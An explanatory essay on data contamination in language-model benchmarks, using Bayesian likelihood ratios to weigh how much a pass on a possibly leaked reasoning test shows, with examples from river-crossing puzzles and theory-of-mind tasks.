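# Does passing a reasoning test show ability when the test may have been in the training data?

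## What is being asked, and what counts as having seen a test

The usual way to find out what a language model can do is to give it a test. Models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and many tests are on the web too, so a model may have seen a test in training. Researchers call this data contamination, or leakage. It makes any good score harder to interpret, most of all on reasoning tests, because a model that has already learned the answer to a question can give it without reasoning.

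In a puzzle from the ninth century or earlier, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other thing. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. The farmer takes the goat over first and later has to bring it back once, so that it is never left alone with the wolf or the cabbage. Suppose someone gives a language model this puzzle, and it answers "seven" and lists the crossings in the right order.

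### Three ways to get the answer right

The model may have worked the answer out by keeping track of who was on which bank and rejecting every move that left a bad pair behind. It may have recalled the puzzle and its solution from its training text. Or it may have copied a template, meaning that it matched the question to a familiar type and reused the usual solution pattern without checking that the pattern fitted. Template copying differs from recall in that it applies an old solution to a question that may differ from the original.

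All three routes lead to the same answer, "seven", so the answer alone doesn't show which route the model took. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, draw a similar division between memorization (near word-for-word retrieval), comprehension (learned associations that survive some rewording) and reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps whose number and choice depend on the problem. Template copying falls mostly under comprehension. They conclude that examiners should grade the written steps as well as the final answer. That helps less with this puzzle, because the steps are also widely available online.

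Changing the puzzle helps more. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) kept the animals but rewrote the constraints in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 new problems. The traveller weighs 60 kg and the raft holds 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and a dove weigh 1 kg each, and holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The goat can now cross first, and the wolf, cabbage and dove can cross together on the second trip out, so the right answer is three crossings. A model that recites the old solution gets it wrong. Four of the strongest models of 2026 averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this item, with partial credit for intermediate steps, so it is unlikely that all four were reciting it.

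Older models often recited answers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles and on versions with small edits that made the answers obvious. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, solved 79.4% of the originals and 17.5% of the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, solved 87.6% and 74.2%, so recitation had decreased but not disappeared.

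A model can also reach the right answer by copying a template. One puzzle in the set has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and the standard proof relies on a quantity that no meeting can change. The trivial version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Here they can all end up the same colour, because each purple can meet a yellow and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it applied the standard proof, found that the contradiction no longer appeared, and stopped. It never mentioned pairing purples with yellows, though an examiner checking only the final answer would have given it full marks.

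### How tests get into training text

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a program gives the model stretches of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained this way on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered archive of web pages, and the model went through its copy of Wikipedia more than three times. The procedure does not distinguish between learning a method and memorizing a passage, because both make the next word easier to predict.

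Current models then go through further training phases, together called post-training. In these phases, Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, imitates worked examples, learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Test material can enter at any of these points, and post-training is a likely place because developers want to train on the kind of question that tests contain.

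A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level maths word problems. Its makers, like most, published the questions so that others could check results. People then paste the questions into code repositories, quote them in papers and discuss them on forums, and later web crawls collect them for training data. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI noted early on that test content gets into training data "simply because such content often exists on the web." They tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining would have cost too much. Developers still filter, mostly by looking for long runs of matching words, and researchers still find test questions in the filtered data.

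### Degrees of exposure

"The model had seen the test" can mean several things. Exposure is the general term for when training data contains a test item, a reworded copy of it, or close practice material for it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for such material. Their searches and findings include examples of nearly every degree of exposure.

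The clearest case of having seen a test is an exact copy, where a training text contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. For example, puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, have been found verbatim in reinforcement-learning data.

A semantic duplicate is training text that differs in wording from a test item but teaches a model what it needs to solve it. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a list of lists into one plain list. The training data contained a function that does this, but with different variable names and a different method. It calls itself on each inner list, while the benchmark's own solution uses a stack, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

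A more distant form of exposure is training on other items from the same benchmark. The model has never seen the question it is tested on, but it has seen similar ones by the same authors, with the same quirks. Spiesberger and colleagues created this situation on purpose by training models on half of a benchmark and testing them on the other half.

In the loosest sense, a model has seen a test if it trained on other problems in the same format. Besides the verbatim ZebraLogic items, the Olmo data contained many "Zebra puzzles" that were built the same way as the benchmark's but were much simpler.

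When a model has seen only questions similar to those on the test, it is unclear whether exposure is still a problem, since people also learn by practising. Nwadike and colleagues treat the concern as a matter of quantity. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next from something like muscle memory. There is no obvious threshold between the two.

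Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, respond to this blurriness by defining contamination by its effect. They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better on a benchmark than its performance on a similar reference test would predict. They treat contamination as worst when the advantage disappears once the questions are reworded, less serious when it disappears only on new questions of the same sort, and least serious when it disappears only on a different benchmark for the same task. This definition suits their purpose, which is to catch inflated scores without access to the training data. For weighing a pass as evidence, it is better to define exposure by what was in the training data and treat whether it raised the score as a separate, empirical question, because a model can have seen a test and gained nothing from it.

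It also matters whether an answer leaked with the question, and whether that answer was right. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers sort leaks partly by whether the answer leaked too. Someone may have posted the question without getting a reply, so that a model could recognize the question but would have no answer to recall. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) would not count that as contamination unless something in the text hinted at the right answer. The question may also have leaked with a wrong answer. A model that recalls a mistake from a forum post loses a mark. But audits do find errors in published answer keys, and if the leaked mistake came from the benchmark's own key, a model that recalls it gains a mark while a model that solves the problem correctly loses one.

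### What a pass is supposed to show

Capability here means the ability to solve problems of a given kind reliably, including new ones. It comes in degrees, but treating it as something a system either has or lacks simplifies the arithmetic. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines it as a stable pattern of performance across similar conditions, "neither a benchmark label nor the outcome of a single sample." A single failure is weak evidence because it may result from ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer, and a single success can be just as misleading.

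People who report a pass tend to conflate three claims: that the system can solve this item, that it can solve items of this kind, and that it can reason in general. For the farmer's puzzle, the first claim is that the system gives the right answer to the wolf, goat and cabbage question. A pass more or less settles that, however the system got the answer. The second claim covers river crossings with other passengers, other boats and other rules about which passengers can't be left together. Exposure to the test weakens the inference from the first claim to the second, because a recalled answer is enough to establish the first but is no evidence for the second.

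The third claim would be doubtful even if no test had ever leaked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that wider conclusions from a score rest on more intermediate inferences, each with its own conditions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that a result can support several limited claims without supporting the longer argument built from them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using the scores of 53 models. If the benchmarks' labels describe what they measure, a model's rank on one bias test should resemble its rank on the others. Yet model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, which is labeled a bias test, were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Sometimes a shared task structure or score format predicted agreement better than a shared label did. The claim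 worth testing here is therefore the middle one, about problems of a kind.

### Bayes' rule and the student who may have seen the exam

How far a pass should raise belief in that middle claim is a question about probabilities, and there is a standard rule for it. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for "the system has the capability" and E for "it passed". Then:

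$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the system has the capability divided by its probability if the system lacks it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, in a medical test this is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. A pass supports the hypothesis only if the ratio is above 1. If systems without the capability pass just as often as systems with it, a pass is no evidence, however hard the test looks.

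Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a student has mastered the term's algebra, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that students who have mastered it pass the exam 90% of the time, and the others pass 10% of the time. If the student passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 and the teacher should now be 90% confident that the student has mastered the algebra.

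Then the teacher learns that the student had the paper, with the answers, the night before. With the answers in hand, a student who knew the algebra would pass perhaps 99% of the time, but one who didn't could memorize them and pass 90% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so the same mark now raises the teacher's confidence that the student knows the algebra from 50% to only about 52%. Nearly all of the change comes from the denominator, the chance of passing without the ability. If the teacher merely suspects a leak, the right figure is between 52% and 90%.

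A teacher can at least estimate these numbers for students. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that this is harder for language models. Decades of research on human minds limit the ways a person might plausibly be solving a problem. They also give a fair idea of the auxiliary factors, meaning things other than the tested ability that affect the result, such as attention or working memory. Much less is known about either for language models, and one of the poorly understood auxiliary factors is the training data itself. A teacher can safely assume that no student has memorized every exam paper ever put online, but this is much harder to assume about a model whose training text covers a large part of the web.

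## How to calculate what a pass is worth

To settle on a figure between 52% and 90%, the teacher has to estimate the probability that the test leaked. Anyone judging a language model by a test that may have leaked has to do the same.

### The ratio when exposure is uncertain

The calculation uses four probabilities. A system with the capability passes the item with probability c. A system without the capability passes with probability g, through luck or some shortcut, if the item was not in its training data, and with probability r if it was. Usually r is higher than g because the system may recall the answer. The probability that the item was in the training data is e.

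An incapable system can therefore reach a pass along two paths. With probability e it met the item in training, and then it passes with probability r. With probability 1 − e it did not, and then it passes with probability g. Only one of these can be true, so the probabilities add:

$$P(E \mid \text{not } H) = e\,r + (1-e)\,g$$

A capable system passes with probability c either way (a simplification), so the likelihood ratio is:

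$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{c}{e\,r + (1-e)\,g}$$

In an invented example, c = 0.9, r = 0.9, g = 0.1 and the prior is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Setting r equal to c means that an incapable system that was exposed to the test is as likely to pass as a capable one. If the test certainly never leaked, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a pass raises the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability that the system has the capability from 0.2 to 0.69. If there is an even chance of exposure, an incapable system passes half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.31.

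| Chance of exposure (e) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior, from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The ratio falls fastest when the chance of exposure is small. A 10% chance cuts it from 9 to 5, so passing a test that is probably clean is much weaker evidence of ability than passing a clean one. This is because incapable systems rarely pass a clean test, so even a small chance of exposure nearly doubles their pass rate, from 0.10 to 0.18.

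The denominator can also be written as g + e(r − g), which is the ordinary rate of undeserved passes plus whatever exposure adds. If exposure adds nothing, r equals g and the ratio stays at 9 no matter how likely a leak is.

A pass is therefore some evidence of the capability unless an incapable system would pass just as often as a capable one, though the evidence can be very weak. At e = 0.95, the ratio is 1.05 and the posterior is 0.21.

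Philosophers of science have a similar problem with instruments. Galileo's contemporaries did not know whether a telescope was reliable, or whether the things it showed were there. In a 2026 Popper Seminar at the LSE, Karim Thébault and Samir Okasha set out probabilistic conditions under which an observation still supports a hypothesis despite complete uncertainty about both, and they called these cases "artefact asymmetry" situations. A test that may have leaked is this kind of instrument, and the asymmetry is that luck and leaks together produce a pass less often than the capability does.

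### Finding out later that the item leaked

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems have the capability, and that half of those 200 and half of the other 800 saw the item in training.

| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the item | 90 of 100 pass | 360 of 400 pass |
| Did not see it | 90 of 100 pass | 40 of 400 pass |

Of the 580 systems that pass, 180 are capable, which gives the earlier figure of 0.31. Suppose an auditor then finds the item in the system's training data. Only the top row still applies. It has 450 passes, 90 of them by capable systems, so the probability drops back to 0.2, its value before the test.

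Statisticians call this explaining away. Capability and exposure are unrelated before the result is known, but either can produce a pass, so once a system has passed, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other, and evidence against one raises it. If the auditor establishes that the item was not in the data, the bottom row applies. Capable systems account for 90 of its 130 passes, so the probability that a passing system is capable is 0.69.

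A pass by itself is also evidence that the system had seen the item. Of the 580 systems that passed, 450 had seen it, so a pass raises the probability from 50% to 78%.

In this example, a confirmed leak cancels all the evidence from the pass because r equals c, so the posterior returns to 0.2. It doesn't fall below 0.2, because the leak is not evidence that the system lacks the capability. If exposed but incapable systems passed only 60% of the time, a pass on a leaked item would still have a ratio of 1.5, and the posterior would be 0.27.

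### Twenty passes on one benchmark

A benchmark usually has hundreds of items, but a long run of correct answers makes up for doubts about any one of them only if the test is clean. In that case, if the items are independent, the ratios multiply, and twenty passes out of twenty give a ratio of 9 to the twentieth power, about 12 billion billion.

Exposure breaks the multiplication, because a benchmark tends to travel as a single file. If one item got into the training data, the other nineteen probably came with it. Suppose exposure is all or nothing, with e = 0.5. A capable system gets all twenty right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An incapable system that saw the file does equally well, and one that did not see it has essentially no chance. The ratio is then:

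$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

One pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 0.2 to 0.31, and twenty passes raise it only to 0.33. The ratio cannot exceed 1/e, which is 2 here, and it reaches 1.98 after the second pass. Twenty correct answers rule out luck, but the main worry is that the test was in the training data.

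The ratio depends heavily on whether items leak together or independently. If each item had a separate 50% chance of having leaked, the ratio would be 1.8 to the twentieth power, or about 127,000. Real benchmarks fall between fully shared and fully independent exposure, since single items also leak on their own. The chance of exposure also varies by item. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data than hard ones, which specialists write in controlled settings and which circulate less. If e is 0.8 for an easy item and 0.1 for a hard one, with the other numbers as before, the ratio for a pass is 1.2 on the easy item and 5 on the hard one. The paper therefore concludes that much of the evidence an old benchmark still provides comes from its few hard, uncontaminated items.

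The ceiling of 1/e also depends on recall being as reliable as ability. If exposed systems without the capability get each item right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for systems that have it, the gap compounds over twenty items, and a perfect score has a ratio of about 21. A long run can therefore separate ability from patchy recall, but not from good recall.

### One fresh question

A fresh question is of the same kind as those on the test but was published too late, or kept too private, to be in the training data. For such a question, e is zero and the ratio is 9. After one pass on the old test, the odds were 0.45 to 1. A pass on a fresh question raises them to 4.05 to 1, so the probability rises from 0.31 to about 0.80. This is a much larger increase than nineteen more passes on the old test would produce.

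It also makes a leak less likely as the explanation for the earlier pass. Because the system now looks capable, it could have passed the old item without a leak, so the chance that the item leaked drops from 78% to 58%.

Raphaël Millière and Jennifer Hu suggest choosing the next experiment by how much uncertainty about the subject it is expected to remove (seminar abstract, circulated by Hughes, 2026, in *MQ Philosophy WIP*, a Sydney mailing list announcement). In the example, after one pass on the old benchmark, an examiner could ask a second question from it or a fresh one. The second old question would leave the probability at 0.33 after a pass and 0.20 after a failure, while the fresh one would leave it at 0.80 after a pass and 0.05 after a failure. If both are equally easy to ask, the examiner has no reason to choose the old one.

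This calculation assumes that an incapable system would pass the fresh question only 10% of the time. A system that copies templates may pass much more often if the question closely follows an old pattern. If such systems pass 60% of the time, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, and a pass is only weak evidence of ability even though the question is new.

### Failures tell less too

On a clean test, capable systems fail 10% of the time and incapable ones 90%, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. With an even chance of exposure, half of the incapable systems had the answers available. This lowers the failure rate of incapable systems overall to 50%, so the ratio becomes 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the probability that a system is capable is 0.2 before the test, a failure lowers it to 0.03 on the clean test and 0.05 on the possibly leaked test.

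A failure is still much stronger evidence than a pass here, since it shifts the odds by a factor of 5, compared with 1.8 for a pass. This is one reason to take a model's failures on famous problems seriously, even though its successes on them mean little.

A competent system can still fail a test because of auxiliary factors. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call overlooking this possibility "auxiliary oversight". Suppose the marking software misreads one in five correct answers from any system. The pass rate falls from 90% to 72% for capable systems and from 50% to 40% for incapable ones, so the ratio for a pass is still 1.8. But the failure rates rise to 28% and 60%, which moves the ratio for a failure from 0.2 to 0.47. A fault that affects all systems equally therefore makes failures much less informative without changing how informative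 passes are.

### What the formula assumes

The simple formula assumes that exposure and capability are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful because, according to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed. Sorting models into "exposed" and "clean" by date will therefore tend to put the stronger models in the exposed group. To avoid this problem, the paper compares scores on the original version of each item with scores on a paraphrase that needs the same skill. A model that relies only on the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorized the published wording should do better on the original.

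If exposure depends on ability, the calculation needs two chances of exposure, one for capable systems and one for incapable systems. Only the second affects the likelihood ratio of a pass, because a capable system passes at the same rate whether or not it saw the item. Say 70% of capable systems and 30% of incapable ones were exposed. The ratio is then 0.9/0.34, or 2.6, and the posterior is 0.40. Explaining away is also weaker, because exposure is now itself a sign of a stronger system. Discovering the leak lowers the posterior only to 0.37, rather than back to the prior of 0.2. If weaker developers are more likely to train on tests, so that the two percentages are swapped, the posterior is 0.25 after a pass and 0.10, below the prior, after a pass on an item known to have leaked.

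Exposure might also help capable systems avoid careless mistakes. If it raised their pass rate to 0.99, the ratio at e = 0.5 would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9. A bigger complication is that practice material may teach the capability itself. The hypothesis is about what the system can do at the time of the test, so a system that learned the skill from leaked practice problems counts as capable. This is another reason exposure and capability may be related.

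The number of attempts also matters. The common measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Even on a clean item, an incapable system with g = 0.1 succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time, and the ratio drops from 9 to about 1.5. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that the measure often gives unstable and misleading rankings, and they replace it with a posterior for the model's underlying success probability.

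Their approach also drops the pretence that a system either has a capability or lacks it. Let θ be a system's pass rate on fresh questions of the kind, anywhere between 0 and 1. If exposed systems pass at rate r whatever their θ, the probability of a pass becomes:

$$P(E \mid \theta) = e\,r + (1-e)\,\theta$$

Someone who starts with no view, giving every value of θ equal weight, expects a pass rate of 0.50. One pass on a clean test raises that expectation to 0.67, but one pass with e = 0.5 and r = 0.9 raises it only to 0.56. Possible exposure therefore still weakens the evidence from a pass when capability is treated as a matter of degree. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course, testing which of several capability intervals a model falls in. In all such methods, recalled answers raise the estimate as solved ones do unless the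 calculation includes a term for exposure.

Items can also call on several abilities at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a method that rates how much each item demands of each ability, then uses Bayes' rule to infer a profile of the system's abilities from its pattern of passes and failures. Results from only one system aren't enough to determine whether an ability counts for more in the tasks or the system has more of it. A leak would make the profile even harder to interpret, because a recalled answer to a demanding item looks like high ability.

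### Strategies, and evidence from inside the model

The hypothesis "lacks the capability" covers several quite different systems. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a finer set of hypotheses, each about a system's strategy, meaning how it represents a problem and what it computes. For the farmer's river crossing, the hypotheses would be that the system tracks who is on which bank, recalls the answer, or copies a template. Each hypothesis gets a prior and makes particular results more or less probable, depending on what the task demands.

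Auxiliary factors enter by averaging. The evaluator doesn't know whether the item leaked or whether the prompt's format threw the model off, so the evaluator works out the chance of a pass in each case and weights it by how probable the case is. The technical name is marginalization. For a strategy S and an auxiliary factor a:

$$P(E \mid S) = \sum_a P(a \mid S)\,P(E \mid S, a)$$

The formula with e is the simplest example, since its only factor is exposure, which has two possible values. The abstract also mentions prompt formatting and artefacts of tokenization, the way a model's software splits text into pieces. Each of these adds another average, usually over probabilities that nobody has measured.

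According to the abstract, the value of behavioural and mechanistic evidence therefore depends on what the evaluator already knows. Behavioural evidence is what a system does when tested, and mechanistic evidence identifies the internal parts that produce the behaviour. Researchers know less about how language models solve problems than about how people do, so more strategies remain possible for a model, and many of them predict the same score. Suppose the tracking hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, recall 0.5 and template copying 0.3, and all three produce the right answer to the original puzzle 90% of the time. After a pass, the probabilities are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Mechanistic evidence can separate hypotheses when behavioural evidence cannot, according to the abstract.

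*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a simpler case. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but this shows only that the information is there. When researchers erased that information, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using it. A comparable experiment on the river puzzle would look for an internal record of who is on which bank, alter it, and see whether the model's next crossing changes to match. If the crossing changed to match in 80% of systems that track the banks and 10% of the others, this result would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the probability that the model tracks the banks from 0.31 to 0.78.

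That is about as good as one fresh question. The case against behavioural evidence is convincing for old, public tests, where all the strategies would lead to a pass. It is weaker for tests designed so that the strategies would produce different answers. Millière and Buckner recommend such tests alongside work on mechanisms.

Mechanistic methods may also be less dependable than the ratio of 8 assumes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for mapping internal features or circuits onto everyday psychological categories are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in severe behavioural testing across many contexts. Fragility weakens the evidence from a positive result, just as exposure does. If there is an even chance that the method is broken and gives a positive result half the time whether or not the model has the ability, the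 ratio falls from 8 to 2.2 and the posterior from 0.78 to 0.49.

Mechanistic evidence is also scarce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls it the strongest kind for claims about machine cognition, but finds that most of the evidence in every area is behavioural. Mechanistic evidence is best for models' representations of the world, though mostly in narrow domains such as the state of a game board, and it is almost entirely missing for language models working as agents. So people still judge most claims about reasoning by interpreting test scores.

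### Hard inputs and honest disagreement

The ratio depends most on e and r, the two inputs about exposure, which are also the hardest to estimate. Starting from the ratio of 1.8 and changing one input at a time, lowering e from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ratio to 5, and lowering r from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it to 3. Lowering c from 0.9 to 0.8 only reduces it to 1.6, and raising g from 0.1 to 0.25, the rate for blind guessing among four options, also reduces it to about 1.6.

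Few people can know e. According to the entry on model evaluation in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, it is often infeasible to find out whether a particular item was in a model's training data, which may be enormous, secret or both. *LogitTrace* (2025) starts from the same difficulty and relies partly on experiments that deliberately plant items in training data. These experiments show what exposure looks like in a model, but not how often it happened to a commercial one. Audits of openly published training data measure the rate of exposure, but only for models trained on that data.

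Knowing e is not enough to determine r, because a model can memorize a test item without using it to answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) draws on earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguishes memorization, where the model has stored an item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) counted a multiple-choice question as memorized if the model could reproduce the answer options exactly from the question alone, then compared accuracy on memorized and other questions. The results went against the common assumption that memorization directly improves performance. This is plausible because a model can memorize all four options without knowing which is right. The memorized questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest, so this comparison does not measure r cleanly.

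A single pass can't separate the chance of exposure from r. An even chance of exposure with r = 0.5 gives a ratio of 3, and so does a one-in-four chance with r = 0.9. Over twenty items with shared exposure, the first pair of values gives a ratio of about 255,000 and the second gives 4. Someone who knows only that leaks are "moderately likely to matter" could defend either pair.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, see the same model pass the same item. Ana gives the capability a prior of 0.5, thinks a leak is unlikely (e = 0.1) and doubts that it would help much (r = 0.6). With c = 0.9 and g = 0.1, her ratio is 6 and her posterior is 0.86. Ben starts with a prior of 0.1, thinks the item has almost certainly been on the web (e = 0.8), expects recall to work well (r = 0.9) and thinks shortcuts are more likely to work than Ana does (g = 0.2). With the same c, his ratio is 1.2 and his posterior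 is 0.12. Both calculations are correct, and Ana and Ben can't tell from the pass alone whose inputs are better.

Ana and Ben disagree partly because of their priors and partly because of their views of the test. With Ana's prior and his own view of the test, Ben's probability would be 0.54. With his own prior and Ana's view of the test, it would be 0.40. More passes on the same benchmark would barely change it, but passes on fresh questions would raise it. If the model passes three independent fresh questions, Ben's probability reaches 0.92, even with his higher estimate for shortcuts, and Ana's is above 0.99.

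Some disagreements can't be resolved this way. Millière and Buckner trace many disputes about language models to often unstated assumptions about what words such as "reasoning" mean and which evidence is relevant. If Ben thinks that a system could pass every fresh question and still not be reasoning, g equals c for him, so the ratio is 1 and no number of passes will change his mind. He and Ana would first have to agree on what the capability is.

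## The view that a pass shows little until prior exposure is ruled out

Several critics of language-model testing hold a view close to Ben's. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that evaluators can rarely rule out contamination, and that this weakens the inference from a score to a capability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. Landgrebe and Smith grant that a model may have the capability even if a compromised benchmark fails to show it.

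A 2023 article by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis in Communications of the ACM gives testers rules that address the same worry. The first is to avoid brain teasers that are well known in the scientific or popular literature, because the model may have memorized the answer. Marcus and Davis single out the muddy children puzzle, in which each child must deduce from the others' behaviour whether their own forehead is muddy. They call it a terrible test of whether a model understands other minds, because people who haven't heard it find it hard and the solution is widely available online. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes one way around this problem, which is to pair the classic puzzle with new stories that have the same logical structure, such as a safety inspection or a singing contest.

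Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval", which could let a model pass a test without having stored it or reasoned about it. On his account, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, rather than returning an exact record as a database does, so the result can fit a question that was never in that text. If he is right, searching the training data for exact copies of the test isn't enough, because a new question that resembles many old ones would also be a weak test.

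### The dispute over false beliefs

A test case for these arguments came in 2023 and involved theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test this ability in children with false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-contents task, a child learns that a crayon box holds sweets and must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it, and the right answer is the basket.

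In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models written tasks of both types. The classic versions were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each type in August 2021. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside the bag, and she reads the label. A GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". In the first version of the study, the model solved 90% of the tasks, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

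Marcus and Davis were unimpressed by the model's success on Kosinski's false-belief tasks. The tasks followed two papers from the 1980s that scientific articles had cited more than 11,000 times, and at least seven English Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. The model could describe them on request. Kosinski's stories were new, but the model had been exposed to a large amount of similar material, which could teach it a template such as "the person expects what is written on the label". Marcus and Davis said that retraining the model on text with every mention of false-belief experiments removed would settle the matter, though they didn't expect anyone to do it.

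Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, used a method that takes less work. He changed a detail in each of two Kosinski stories so that the usual answer became wrong. The first was the story about Sam's bag. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and John comes back. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer for two sentences about each story. The first sentence is about what the character believes. The second is about what Sam loves eating (she is delighted with her find) or where the character will look for the cat.

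| Change to the story | Wrong answer, belief | Wrong answer, food or search |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
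| Mark phones John to say he is moving the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The failure in the last row is the most damaging. The story is almost the same as before, and the question requires no understanding of transparency or trust, only that Mark knows where he put the cat. GPT-3.5 still answered that he thought it was in the basket.

The results also depended on details that should not matter. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported a wrong answer to the food question about the transparent bag, which he later traced to an extra space in the prompt. The model preferred "chocolate" with the space and "popcorn" without it.

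Ullman argued that evaluators should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, partly because people readily see minds where there are none. Ullman also argued that a revealing failure can outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is above 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it has memorized a table.

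A system with a general method and a system with a table would both get the 100 easy questions right, so those answers have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leave an even prior at 50%. If a system with the method fails on 213 × 261 one time in ten, and a system with only the table always fails, a failure lowers the probability that the system has the method from 50% to 9%. The size of that drop depends on how often a capable system would fail. Many people who know how to multiply would get that product wrong in their heads. If a capable system fails half the time, the probability falls only to 33%.

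### Kosinski's controls and the missing inference

Kosinski revised the tasks during 2023 and made them much harder to pass by following a template. Each false-belief story now came with three true-belief controls, nearly identical stories in which the character had no reason to be wrong. For example, Sam might open the bag and look, the label might be correct, or a cousin might tell her what was inside. Every story also had a reversed version, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. Each task therefore had eight stories with two questions each, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve it. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would get the original story right but fail the controls.

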